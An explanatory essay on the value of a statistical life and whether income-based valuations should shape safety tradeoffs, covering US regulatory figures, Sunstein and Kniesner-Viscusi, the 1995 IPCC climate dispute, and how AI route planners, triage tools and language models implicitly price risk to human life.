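# Whether AI Safety Tradeoffs Should Value Human Lives by Income

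## How a risk of death is given a price

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Governments use it to decide whether a crash barrier, a pollution limit or a workplace rule is worth its cost. The VSL is one of several sums called "the value of a life". Others include the damages courts award to bereaved families, life insurance payouts, and economists' estimates of the wages a dead person would have earned. For the same person, these sums can differ by a factor of five or ten, and most tend to rise with income.

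Software now helps make these decisions. An AI system that weighs safety against cost puts some value on human lives, whether or not anybody chose that value. If the value is based on what people are willing to pay, the system will protect a rich person more readily than a poor one. Whether it should do so is partly a question about AI and partly an old question about what the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures.

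### One expected death in 100,000 people

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard example. In a group of 100,000 people, a policy would cut each person's risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, so on average one fewer of them would die. If the average person would pay $100 for this reduction, the group would pay $10 million in total. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not on a price anyone has put on their own certain death.

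The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people often enough that the EPA proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", expressed in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million becomes $10 in that unit, which better conveys that it is the price of a small change in risk. The agency's rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000.

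### The formula, and why it rises with wealth

Economists derive the VSL from a model of one person over one short period, usually a year. The person has wealth w and dies during the year with probability p. Write u(w) for the utility (the economist's measure of wellbeing) of having w and living, and v(w) for the utility of dying and leaving w to one's heirs. Expected utility is then

EU = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

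Now raise the risk by a tiny amount dp. The person loses [u(w) − v(w)]·dp. A small payment dw gives back [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]·dw, where u′(w) and v′(w) are the utility of one more dollar to the living person and to the heirs. Set the loss equal to the gain, solve for dw/dp, and the result is

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator is what a dollar is worth to them, averaged over survival and death, weighted by their probabilities. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) uses p for the risk of death, as here. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) uses p for the chance of surviving, which swaps the two weights but changes nothing else.

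The VSL rises with wealth under two mild assumptions: that a dollar is worth more to a person while they are alive than as a bequest, and that each additional dollar is worth no more than the one before.

1. One more dollar adds more to u(w) than to v(w), so the top line grows.
2. One more dollar lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the worth of the next dollar, so the bottom line shrinks or stays put.
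3. The ratio therefore goes up.

If u(w) is the square root of w, heirs are left out, and p is close to zero, the VSL is twice the person's wealth, or $200,000 for someone with $100,000 and $800,000 for someone with $400,000. (Real estimates are far higher, but this example is only meant to show the proportions.) The richer person's VSL is four times as large because survival brings twice the utility, which doubles the numerator, and giving up a dollar loses half as much utility, which halves the denominator. So a good part of the gap arises because a dollar matters less to the richer person. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2015), in *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously*, build on this point by using the value people place on their lives to compare utility between groups.

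The VSL also depends on the size of the risk. Someone who will probably die anyway has little use for money, so they will spend more of it to improve their chance of survival. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. It is negligible at the levels of risk people face in ordinary life. But for a person with no heirs and a 50% chance of dying this year, the formula gives twice the VSL they would have if they were safe.

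The formula holds only for small changes in risk. As Hammitt and Treich point out, usual estimates of the VSL far exceed what most people own, so most could not pay their own VSL to escape certain death. There may also be no sum for which a person would accept certain death.

### Income elasticity

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. Suppose the VSL is $10 million among people who earn $80,000 a year. Among people who earn $40,000, it is then $10 million × (40,000/80,000)^e, where e is the elasticity. That gives $5 million if e is 1, about $7.1 million if e is 0.5 and about $3.5 million if e is 1.5. If e is zero, the VSL is $10 million for both groups. A regulator who applies the same VSL to everyone acts as if e were zero.

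The size of the elasticity is unsettled. Viscusi and Aldy pooled estimates from around the world and got 0.5 to 0.6, while later comparisons between countries give values nearer 1. *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations* (Hammitt 2017) proves that within the standard model the elasticity must exceed a person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly they dislike gambling with their wealth. Hammitt reports that reasonable values of that measure run from about 0.5 to 2.5, with typical estimates from finance at two or more. An elasticity of 0.5 is therefore at the very edge of what the model allows, which suggests that either people's choices depart from the model or the low estimates are too low.

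### Wages and surveys

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Some jobs are more dangerous than others, and if workers know it, employers have to pay more to fill them. Researchers regress wages on the fatality risk of each job, holding constant education, experience, industry and the risk of non-fatal injury. These controls matter because people with high earning power tend to choose safer jobs, so in the raw data the best-paid jobs are often the safest. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk of death. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives* (2018) gives the example of $900 for a risk of 1 in 10,000, which makes a VSL of $9 million.

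The weak point of wage studies is the risk figure. Ideally it would be the risk that workers and employers believe they face, but hardly anyone has collected that, so most studies use the average death rate of an industry or occupation. Early work relied on actuarial data for 37 occupations, which counted all deaths among people in a trade and not just deaths caused by the job. Viscusi and Aldy note that actors ranked among the most endangered workers in these data. Official sources also differed. For wholesale trade in 1992–1995, one US agency reported 3.5 deaths per 100,000 workers and another reported 5.4. An error of that size directly affects the VSL estimate. A fuller US census of workplace deaths, which began in 1992, has helped, and Viscusi uses it to estimate a VSL of $9.6 million after correcting for selective publication by researchers and journals. Better counts of deaths still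 don't show that workers know their risks, and wage studies have no direct evidence on children or retired people.

Researchers can survey anyone, describing a small reduction in risk and asking what the person would pay for it. Countries with poorer data on workplace deaths rely on this method more than the United States does, and it often produces lower figures. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) observe in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that in many such studies, answers vary too little with the size of the risk, possibly because such small risks mean little to people. A person who offers $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should offer nearly $200 to remove twice as much. If the answer is $100 both times, the VSL is $10 million by the first question and $5 million by the second, so the result depends on which question the researcher chose.

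Survey estimates also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay for a risk reduction or what they would accept to go without it. Theory predicts that the two sums will be about equal for small risks, but in surveys the second is often around five times as large, according to Hammitt and Treich. A system designer who uses a VSL from a survey is therefore also choosing whether to treat safety as something people must buy or something they already own.

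### Statistical and identified lives

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1968 essay started much of this literature, wrote that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death". A life is statistical when nobody knows whose life will be lost, and identified when somebody does. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) argues that the difference is one of degree and depends on how much is known about who bears the risk.

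Learning who bears a risk can reverse a decision, a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher John Broome. Hammitt and Treich's version can be illustrated with two people who own $100,000 each, have no heirs and would otherwise be sure to survive the year. A project would bring each of them $12,000 and expose them to an average risk of death of 10%. If they know only the average, each needs about $11,100 to accept the risk, so the project passes. If a test then shows that one of them bears a risk of 20% and the other none, the first needs $25,000 and the second nothing. The project brings them only $24,000 in total, so it now fails, although the expected number of deaths is the same. If the first person were certain to die, no sum would be enough.

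Regulators usually know little about who will die, so they can easily treat lives as statistical. AI systems will often have more information. A triage assistant has details of a particular patient's age, illness and prospects, while the standard example involves 100,000 strangers.

### Lost earnings and life insurance

Before US agencies adopted the VSL, they used the human-capital method, which values a death at the present value of the earnings the person would have had, plus medical expenses. Some agencies called this the cost of a death. The method gives much lower figures than the VSL. Hammitt compares a VSL of about $5 million for American workers with an estimate of $1.1 million for future income and household production. The method also gives a very low figure for anyone whose working life is over.

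The choice between the two methods can decide whether a policy is adopted. In 1982 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule on informing workers about hazardous chemicals and used the human-capital method to value the deaths the rule would prevent. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews such rules for the White House, objected that the costs exceeded the benefits. The government brought in Viscusi to settle the dispute. He changed only the value of a death, from lost earnings to a VSL. This raised the estimated benefits tenfold, and the government adopted the rule.

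The human-capital figure is still useful for measuring the income lost through a death that has already happened, which is close to what a court needs when it compensates a family. It is a poor guide to precautions, because people want to go on living for reasons besides their pay. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* likewise distinguishes funding safety programmes from compensating survivors and from rescuing a trapped miner.

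The amount of life insurance a person buys is a third sum. Life insurance is meant to replace income for those left behind, so a single person with no dependants may sensibly buy none and still pay a lot for a safer car.

### Safety tradeoffs and AI systems

A safety tradeoff is a decision that sets a change in someone's risk of death or injury against cost, delay or another person's risk. AI systems make such decisions, and people make them about AI systems:

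- A car's route planner chooses between a fast road and a slower one with fewer crashes.
- A triage assistant ranks patients for the next free bed.
- An AI developer releases a model now or first spends more time and money on making it safer.

The route planner needs an estimate of the risk and a price for it. Crash data can supply the estimate but not the price. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes a model, for use in routing software, that gives every stretch of road a crash rate with a margin of uncertainty.

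Sometimes a designer writes the price in directly. *Demand Modeling for Advanced Air Mobility* (2024), a study of travel by air taxi, adds to the cost of each trip the value of a statistical life (VSL) multiplied by the risk of a fatal accident. At $10 million and one death per 100 million miles, that is ten cents a mile. The paper describes the VSL as what society will pay "to save a life". The EPA warns against that reading, but for risks this small the result is the same.

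A written valuation can use units other than dollars. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner for self-driving cars that minimises a weighted combination of collision risk and lost travel efficiency. The designer sets the weight on risk, and anyone who knows it can work out how much delay the car will incur for a given drop in risk. The designer also decides whose risk counts. In 683 simulated traffic scenes, weighting the car's own risk and that of others equally, rather than counting only the car's own, raised the car's risk by 7 to 9% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8 to 22%.

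Decisions to release an AI model seldom state a value for a human life. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that developers inevitably accept some risk when they release a model, and that judgments such as how much to value a human life are "being made implicitly". An outsider can sometimes infer that value from what a developer does. If a company skips a $20 million test programme that it expects to avert half a death, it has valued an expected death at less than $40 million. A single decision gives only an upper or lower bound, so a closer estimate requires several. Many safety regulators cap the risk of death instead of pricing it, often at one in a million per person per year. According to the paper, most of them seem to have copied their caps from other industries or countries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

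Nobody writes a valuation into a language model, so researchers usually infer one from the model's choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a person who delegates decisions to a model cannot specify preferences for every case in advance, so the model's own tendencies determine the rest. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave models a series of travel choices and estimated from the answers how much money each feature was worth to them. They present the results as a description of the models, not as a standard of correctness. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money six models would accept in exchange for a user's discomfort, with offers from ten cents to €1,000. The average price was €4.56 for an hour's wait and about €193 for pain at half the user's tolerance. But the models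 differed widely, and one of them, Mixtral, turned down €1,000 for a ten-kilometre walk. The earlier *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices to infer exchange rates between lives, meaning the number of lives in one group that a model's choices treat as equal to one life in another.

All such estimates assume that there is a stable valuation to measure. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences are largely coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* disputes that a capable model must choose coherently, because a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single valuation fits its choices.

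## The single figure used by US regulators

US federal agencies publish the value they put on preventing one expected death, and each agency uses the same value for everyone its rules affect, whatever their income. This uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) is the best-documented alternative to valuing lives by income, so the designer of an AI system might well copy it. Whether it helps poor people depends on who pays for the safety measures it justifies.

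### What the agencies publish

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) sets $14.1 million for deaths averted in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, compared with the Department of Transportation's $12.5 million for that year.

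Much of the difference comes from the choice of studies. The Department of Transportation averaged nine of 15 wage studies and excluded two of the others because their estimates, both above $20 million, seemed implausibly high. HHS uses the midpoint of the range in a 2016 literature review. The EPA still relies on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, and concedes that they may reflect outdated preferences. No central office sets one figure for all agencies. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's manual for regulatory analysis, recommends no particular VSL, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

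The agencies use different figures but agree not to vary them by income. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) prescribes a "single, nationwide value in each year, regardless of the age, income" or other characteristics of the people affected. If a rule mainly affects infants, disabled passengers or elderly people, analysts tell decision-makers but do not change the VSL. The EPA likewise recommends its figure "regardless of the age, income, or other population characteristics". Robinson, Baxter and Raich explain in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (2021) that HHS uses population averages. Where a rule largely affects the very young or the very old, HHS analysts also test a value based on years of healthy life.

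US regulators use a single VSL for both practical and ethical reasons. The Department of Transportation says its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of people, and cites "other policy reasons" that it doesn't name. The EPA would ideally base the VSL on the preferences of the people each policy affects, but it lacks the time and money to study every such group. It also worries that adjusting the value to the population may imply support for unequal protection. An AI developer with detailed data on its users could not justify a single figure on grounds of convenience.

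### Income over time

The agencies do let income affect the VSL as the country grows richer. The Department of Transportation updates its figure with this formula:

VSL_T = VSL_0 × (P_T / P_0) × (I_T / I_0)^e

Here 0 is the original year, T is the new year, P is a consumer price index, I is real income and e is the income elasticity of the VSL. Between 2012 and 2015 prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%. With e at 1, the department's unrounded 2012 figure of $9.14 million becomes 9.14 × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or about $9.6 million. The department uses median weekly earnings for I because a few very high incomes would raise the mean and make it less representative of the typical traveller.

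The choice of e is a judgment call. Until 2013 the department used 0.55, from Viscusi and Aldy's estimates. Newer studies produced overall estimates of about 1.3 to 1.6, but the department thought the literature unsettled and raised its figure only to 1.0, which HHS also uses. The EPA's analysts work with 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. If real incomes doubled, an agency that used 1.0 would double its VSL, and one that used 0.40 would raise it by about a third.

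This gives future Americans a higher value purely because they will have more money. In Kearsley's projections, earnings grow by 1.117% a year and the VSL rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035, both in 2025 dollars. Before discounting, a death averted in 2035 therefore counts for about 11% more than one averted in 2026.

The evidence that the VSL rises with income comes largely from comparing richer and poorer people at the same time. Yet the EPA's scientific advisers supported an adjustment for higher future incomes, "though not for cross-sectional differences in income". The agency therefore uses the gap between rich and poor Americans to predict how a richer America will value safety, but doesn't apply that gap to rich and poor Americans themselves. The Department of Transportation admits that it can't say with confidence whether the income elasticity across people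 matches the elasticity over time. The EPA's approach is defensible because the higher figure for 2035 will apply to everyone alive then, so nobody's life will be valued below a neighbour's. But this is an argument about fairness, and it doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone.

### Fine particles and ozone

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), citing uncertainty. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* quotes the agency as saying it will keep measuring emissions until it is "confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". The agency considers its earlier practice an error that overstated what it knew. A 2024 analysis of tighter emission limits for stationary combustion turbines had valued these benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year.

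That estimate was already a range, and uncertainty about a benefit's size is usually a reason to report a wide range. Leaving the entry blank affects the dollar total the same way as entering zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) makes this objection, and another essay in that journal, *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, objects that the change breaks with a consensus on valuing mortality risk that agencies had followed for decades under successive administrations. Krupnick also rejects the agency's case in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. In *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, Milford (2026), a former member of the EPA's Science Advisory Board, concedes that the agency's analyses are imperfect but points out that the original turbine proposal used methods the EPA had been refining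 for a generation.

The EPA still recommends a VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars on its public page, last updated on 26 January 2026, but it no longer applies that figure to these two pollutants. Between 2004 and 2008, its air office took the milder step of using a VSL about 11% lower. Both policies treat rich and poor alike, so using the same value for everyone does not guarantee a high value.

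The EPA has since left health benefits out of other air rules, including two that Milford describes. When the agency proposed looser controls on commercial sterilisation plants, it estimated the industry's savings but not the harm from more exposure to the carcinogen ethylene oxide. When it finalised weaker standards for municipal waste combustors than it had proposed in 2024, it did not estimate the lost health benefits. Milford expects such analysis to produce rules that permit more pollution.

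The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to use benefit-cost analysis to set the national limit on fine particles in outdoor air. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the tighter limit set under President Biden (King, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, 2026). In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026).

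### Who pays for a safety rule

Suppose a rule costs each person $90 and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $100 per person, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. Someone who would pay only $50 for that reduction ends up $40 worse off if they bear the cost themselves, but gains safety worth $50 to them if other people bear it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein builds a general challenge to the uniform VSL on this point. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, imagines poor people with a VSL of $1 million, rich people with a VSL of $20 million and a government that uses $10 million for both. A poor person would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, and the government acts as if they would pay $100. What this does to them depends on the policy:

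- If the government makes grants for local safety programmes, poor communities gain, because the higher figure helps them qualify and they don't pay. They might still prefer cash, and they could lose if the money came out of a programme that helped them more.
- If the government regulates cars and buyers bear the whole cost, poor buyers lose. They may have to pay up to $100 for safety that is worth $10 to them.
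- If a rule protects construction workers and wealthier customers pay for it, the workers gain, provided it doesn't cost them wages or jobs.

Air pollution rules are harder, because poor people usually pay part of the cost and get part of the benefit. In one of Sunstein's cases, they pay $392 million (49% of $800 million) and receive benefits of $20 million (2% of $1 billion). In another, they pay $51 million (51% of $100 million) and receive $1.96 billion (98% of $2 billion). The benefit figures use the government's VSL. If the benefits consist entirely of lower risks of death, using the poor people's own VSL reduces the $1.96 billion to $196 million, which is still nearly four times what they pay.

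Sunstein accepts that poor buyers may lack information or give too little weight to the future, and that a safety mandate could then help them. But he wants evidence of this, and doubts that any such mistake could justify making them spend as much on car safety as rich people choose to.

A uniform VSL does not distort the total when a rule reduces everyone's risk equally. If half of 100,000 people would pay $50 each and the other half $150, their total is $10 million, the same as the uniform figure gives. A rule that costs $90 per person then produces a surplus, and how the cost is divided determines who gets it. If everyone pays $90, the first half lose $40 each and the second half gain $60. If the first half paid $40 each and the second half $140, everyone would gain $10. A uniform VSL does distort the total when a rule mainly protects rich people or mainly protects poor people. Kniesner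 and Viscusi (2023), in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*, therefore favour an average VSL where the people a rule affects resemble the workers in the wage studies.

### Equal respect and public insult

Defenders of the uniform VSL argue that using it treats people as equals and gives harm to the poor the same weight as harm to the rich. This argument is persuasive where one party puts another at risk. For example, if a factory owner weighed the cost of a filter against a VSL based on the neighbours' income, a cheaper filter would be justified in a poor district. The residents would breathe dirtier air and get none of the savings.

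The argument is weaker where people buy their own safety. Someone on a tight budget who would rather spend $90 on rent than on a slightly safer car has made a reasonable choice. Overruling them because a richer person would choose differently is hard to justify as a form of respect.

Another defence is that announcing unequal values does harm in itself. In its 2003 analysis of an air pollution plan called Clear Skies, the EPA cut the value of averting deaths among people aged 65 and over by 37%. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off", groups for older people protested, and the agency dropped the discount. Kniesner and Viscusi link the reaction to loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. In their account, those who receive a lower value than others feel that the government has taken something from them. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety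 Commission set the VSL of children at twice that of adults, but it too withdrew its policy, in February 2026, partly because it feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on it, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

This harm doesn't depend on who pays, since people can resent a low official value even when it spares them an expense. Regulators can often avoid the insult, for instance by leaving a car's extra safety features optional so that poorer buyers can decline them without anyone publishing a lower figure for their lives. The argument applies more to announcing unequal values than to using them. An AI system could apply them silently and offend nobody until a researcher measured its choices, so the case against doing so has to rest on what happens to the people whose risks it discounts.

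### Redistribution through regulation

A uniform VSL can also redistribute. Kniesner and Viscusi measure this effect by dividing the government's VSL by each person's own. To estimate individual VSLs, they scale an average of $11 million by American workers' earnings, using income elasticities of 1.0 and 0.6.

| Place in the earnings distribution | Own VSL, elasticity 1.0 | Uniform VSL ÷ own | Own VSL, elasticity 0.6 | Uniform VSL ÷ own |
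|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $5.7 million | 1.9 | $7.8 million | 1.4 |
| 25th percentile | $7.7 million | 1.4 | $9.0 million | 1.2 |
| Median | $11.1 million | 1.0 | $11.1 million | 1.0 |
| 75th percentile | $17.4 million | 0.6 | $14.8 million | 0.7 |
| 90th percentile | $26.9 million | 0.4 | $20.5 million | 0.5 |

With an elasticity of 1.0, the government values risks to a worker at the 10th percentile at nearly twice what that worker would, and risks to a worker at the 90th percentile at less than half what that worker would. Estimates taken directly from wage data, without an assumed elasticity, vary even more, from $5.5 million at the 10th percentile to $34.8 million at the 90th.

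Kniesner and Viscusi call the difference a subsidy to the low earner, but it is one only if somebody else pays. A worker at the 10th percentile who bears the full cost of a rule that barely passes pays about $1.90 for each dollar's worth of safety. Adding a further multiplier for poor people's benefits, as some advocates of distributional weights would, makes this worse, as Sunstein points out, because it lets through rules that cost them still more. (The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 introduced weights by income, which Viscusi disputes in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*.)

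Even when richer people pay for it, safety is an inefficient way to help poorer people. In the $90 example, the person who values the risk reduction at $50 would be better off with the $90. Sunstein agrees that taxation seems the most natural way to redistribute, but is open to other ways if politics blocks it. I think that matters a good deal in practice, because if the person will never get the cash, the choice is between safety worth $50 to them and nothing.

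### The same price for everyone's risk

Kniesner and Viscusi argue that fairness in safety policy should concern the rate at which a government trades money for risk, not the resulting levels of risk. Equal outcomes can cost a great deal. They describe a county in North Carolina that had put its old landfill on farmland and, to be fair to farmers, proposed to put the next one beside the suburbs, on a site adjoining the county's most affluent development. The county dropped the plan after residents showed how much property tax it would lose.

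They would start every analysis with the same VSL for everyone. If a government then wants to favour disadvantaged people, it should use one standard adjustment across all agencies, base it on a criterion such as income rather than race, and state how much efficiency the adjustment sacrifices. For instance, a targeted programme that spends $22 million per expected death averted makes sense only if the government values reducing its beneficiaries' risks at twice the average VSL of $11 million. Officials can then ask whether they intend to give those risks double weight.

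Their survey of the wage evidence also contains what seems to me a better reason for using a single figure. Studies of immigrants from Mexico find lower VSLs than for native workers, and sometimes a VSL of zero, especially for those who speak little English. Kniesner and Viscusi cite evidence that some disadvantaged groups face a separate and worse job market, in which they take greater risks for less extra pay. A low estimate may therefore reflect bad job offers rather than a weak desire to stay alive. A regulator who used group-specific estimates would treat the effects of those offers as the workers' preferences. This doesn't justify the $90 rule, because a worker with bad job offers still has little money to spend on safety.

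Kniesner and Viscusi make an exception where the people who benefit also pay, and would follow private values there. Viscusi once advised the Federal Aviation Administration to use a higher VSL than the rest of the Department of Transportation, since air passengers are richer than average and pay for safety in their fares. The department's guidance rules this out by applying one value to every mode of travel. Kniesner and Viscusi are more cautious about using a below-average VSL, since buyers of cheap used cars still expect a reasonable standard of safety. But the exception brings their position close to Sunstein's.

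The same distinction applies to self-driving cars. A passenger who takes a slower, safer road gives up their own time for their own safety, so there is a case for letting them choose. A pedestrian beside the road hasn't agreed to the risk the car takes and saves no time from it. If the car's software assigned a lower value to a poor pedestrian's life, the passenger would get the benefit.

### When welfare economics gives a common value

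Baker, Chilton, Jones-Lee and Metcalf (2008) asked when a common value follows from welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by their effects on people's wellbeing. The formula for the VSL offers one way to see what it takes. Suppose a government maximises a weighted sum of everyone's expected utility, and write a for the weight on one person. Cutting that person's risk of death by a small amount dp adds

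a·[u(w) − v(w)]·dp

to the sum, where u(w) − v(w) is again the utility the person would lose by dying. The government values everyone's risk equally only if a·[u(w) − v(w)] is the same for all.

Ordinary benefit-cost analysis does not meet this condition. It counts a dollar equally whoever gets it, which gives more weight to the utility of the rich, so it values each person's risk at their own VSL. Counting utility equally doesn't quite meet the condition either. In the earlier square-root example, the person with $400,000 loses twice as much utility by dying as the person with $100,000, so a government that counted their utility equally would still value the richer person's life twice as much. To value the two lives equally, it would have to give the poorer person's utility double weight.

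The same weights then apply to costs. A dollar brings the poorer person twice as much utility, and that utility counts double, so taking a dollar from them is as bad as taking four from the richer person. Suppose the poorer person would pay $50 for a risk reduction and the richer person $200. In the richer person's dollars, the reduction is worth $200 for either of them. If the poorer person has to pay $90 for theirs, the cost counts as $360 and the rule fails. If the richer person pays the $90, it counts as $90 and the rule passes. A regulator who values both lives equally but adds up costs in plain dollars has weighted the benefits but not the costs, and will approve the rule in both cases.

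## Lives in rich and poor countries: climate damage and catastrophic AI risk

US regulators use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for every American, but when the people at risk live in different countries, economists usually adjust it for income. The most common method gives the average American about 40 times the VSL of the average Kenyan. Within the United States, adjusting for income would give someone at the 90th percentile of earnings only roughly five times the VSL of someone at the 10th. Climate economists have argued since the 1990s about whether to adjust for income across countries, and the same question arises for AI because a model built in one country can harm people in all of them.

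### The 1995 climate report

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, was finishing its second major report. One chapter estimated the cost of global warming, including deaths. Its economists, led by David Pearce of University College London, valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to *Global row over value of human life* by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995). They based these values on what each population was willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) gave the values in pounds as £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur.

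The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause damage worth 1.5 to 2% of world output. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so critics feared that governments would use the chapter as an excuse to do nothing. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, accused the chapter of endorsing "the economics of genocide". Michael Grubb, an energy specialist at the Royal Institute of International Affairs, thought the damage estimate was far too definite, since the true cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to 25% of world output.

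India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers that spring demanding that the IPCC drop the calculations. At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil and Cuba vetoed a summary of the work. The Indian magazine Down To Earth adds Peru, and names an Indian, R. K. Pachauri, among the economists. The objecting governments wanted one value for all lives, preferably the higher one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter, and IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the scientists' text, so the meeting ended in deadlock.

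The IPCC settled the matter in the wording of its published *Summary for Policymakers*, which acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. The summary also says that valuing every life at the global average could leave total damage unchanged but greatly raise the developing world's share of it. Using the rich countries' value for everyone would, it says, multiply the total several times.

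A small example shows why. Suppose warming kills 900 people in poor countries and 100 in rich ones.

| Value per life | Total damage | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in poor countries, $1.5 million in rich ones | $240 million | 38% |
| $240,000 everywhere | $240 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $1.5 billion | 90% |

Using the average value doesn't change the total only because $240,000 is the average over the people who die. If 80% of the world's population lived in the poor countries, the average over everyone alive would be $380,000, and the total would rise to $380 million. Using an average as a compromise therefore still requires choosing whom to average over, and that choice matters most when deaths fall disproportionately on the poor.

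### The economists' defence

David Pearce told Times Higher Education that the chapter only reported that people value risks differently and that income affects these valuations. He also warned that valuing everyone equally would end with "allocating all our national income to life-saving". He conceded to New Scientist that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked for one and that averaging would hardly change the conclusions. He saw no scientific basis for using the rich countries' value everywhere.

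He was right that an average doesn't have to change the total. His warning about national income is persuasive for a poor country that pays for its own safety. If people in that country would give up $100,000 to avert one expected death, a government that spent $1.5 million to do so would be taking money that its citizens need more for food and schools.

The warning is weaker for rich countries deciding how much to emit. A rich country that valued every foreign life at $1.5 million would have to give enormous amounts of aid, because aid can avert deaths for much less than that. But people commonly think they owe more to those they endanger than to those they could help. A government can consistently refuse to expose Kenyans to a risk that it wouldn't impose on its own citizens, and still decline to pay for every clinic in Kenya. Valuing lives by willingness to pay misses this distinction,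 because it measures what a farmer would pay for protection from a flood, regardless of who caused the flood.

Meyer also raised a good technical objection. The chapter valued future deaths as if poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's own emissions forecasts assumed they would grow richer. If willingness to pay determines the value of a life, that value should rise with incomes. US agencies make this adjustment for future Americans.

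In its 2001 report, the IPCC moved towards a common value. According to its *The Use of Average Damages*, many analysts find it unacceptable to impose different values for a policy that the international community has to decide together, so they apply an average value of a statistical life to every country. One estimate of that average was about 1 million euros. The IPCC notes that using an average is equivalent to applying distributional weights that offset differences in income. IPCC (2007) described the 2001 report as having recommended uniform weights in order to treat all human beings as equal, but the 2001 passage on averages is more tentative. It offers averaging as a method that "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives, and leaves national perspectives to be handled separately.

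### Benefit transfer

Most countries have no reliable wage studies from which to estimate a VSL. Analysts fill the gap by benefit transfer, which means scaling another country's figure to the difference in income:

VSL(country) = VSL(US) × (income per head in the country ÷ income per head in the US)^e

Here e is the income elasticity of the VSL. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, start from a US figure of $9.631 million and a US income of $55,980 per head. Kenya's income per head in their data is $1,340, or 2.4% of the American figure. The formula then gives:

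| Elasticity | Kenya's VSL | As a multiple of yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $706,000 | 527 |
| 1.0 | $231,000 | 172 |
| 1.5 | $36,000 | 27 |

The choice of elasticity changes a low earner's VSL by perhaps a third within the United States, but twentyfold across an income gap this wide. A Kenyan road scheme that costs $100,000 per expected death averted passes a cost-benefit test at the first two elasticities and fails at the third.

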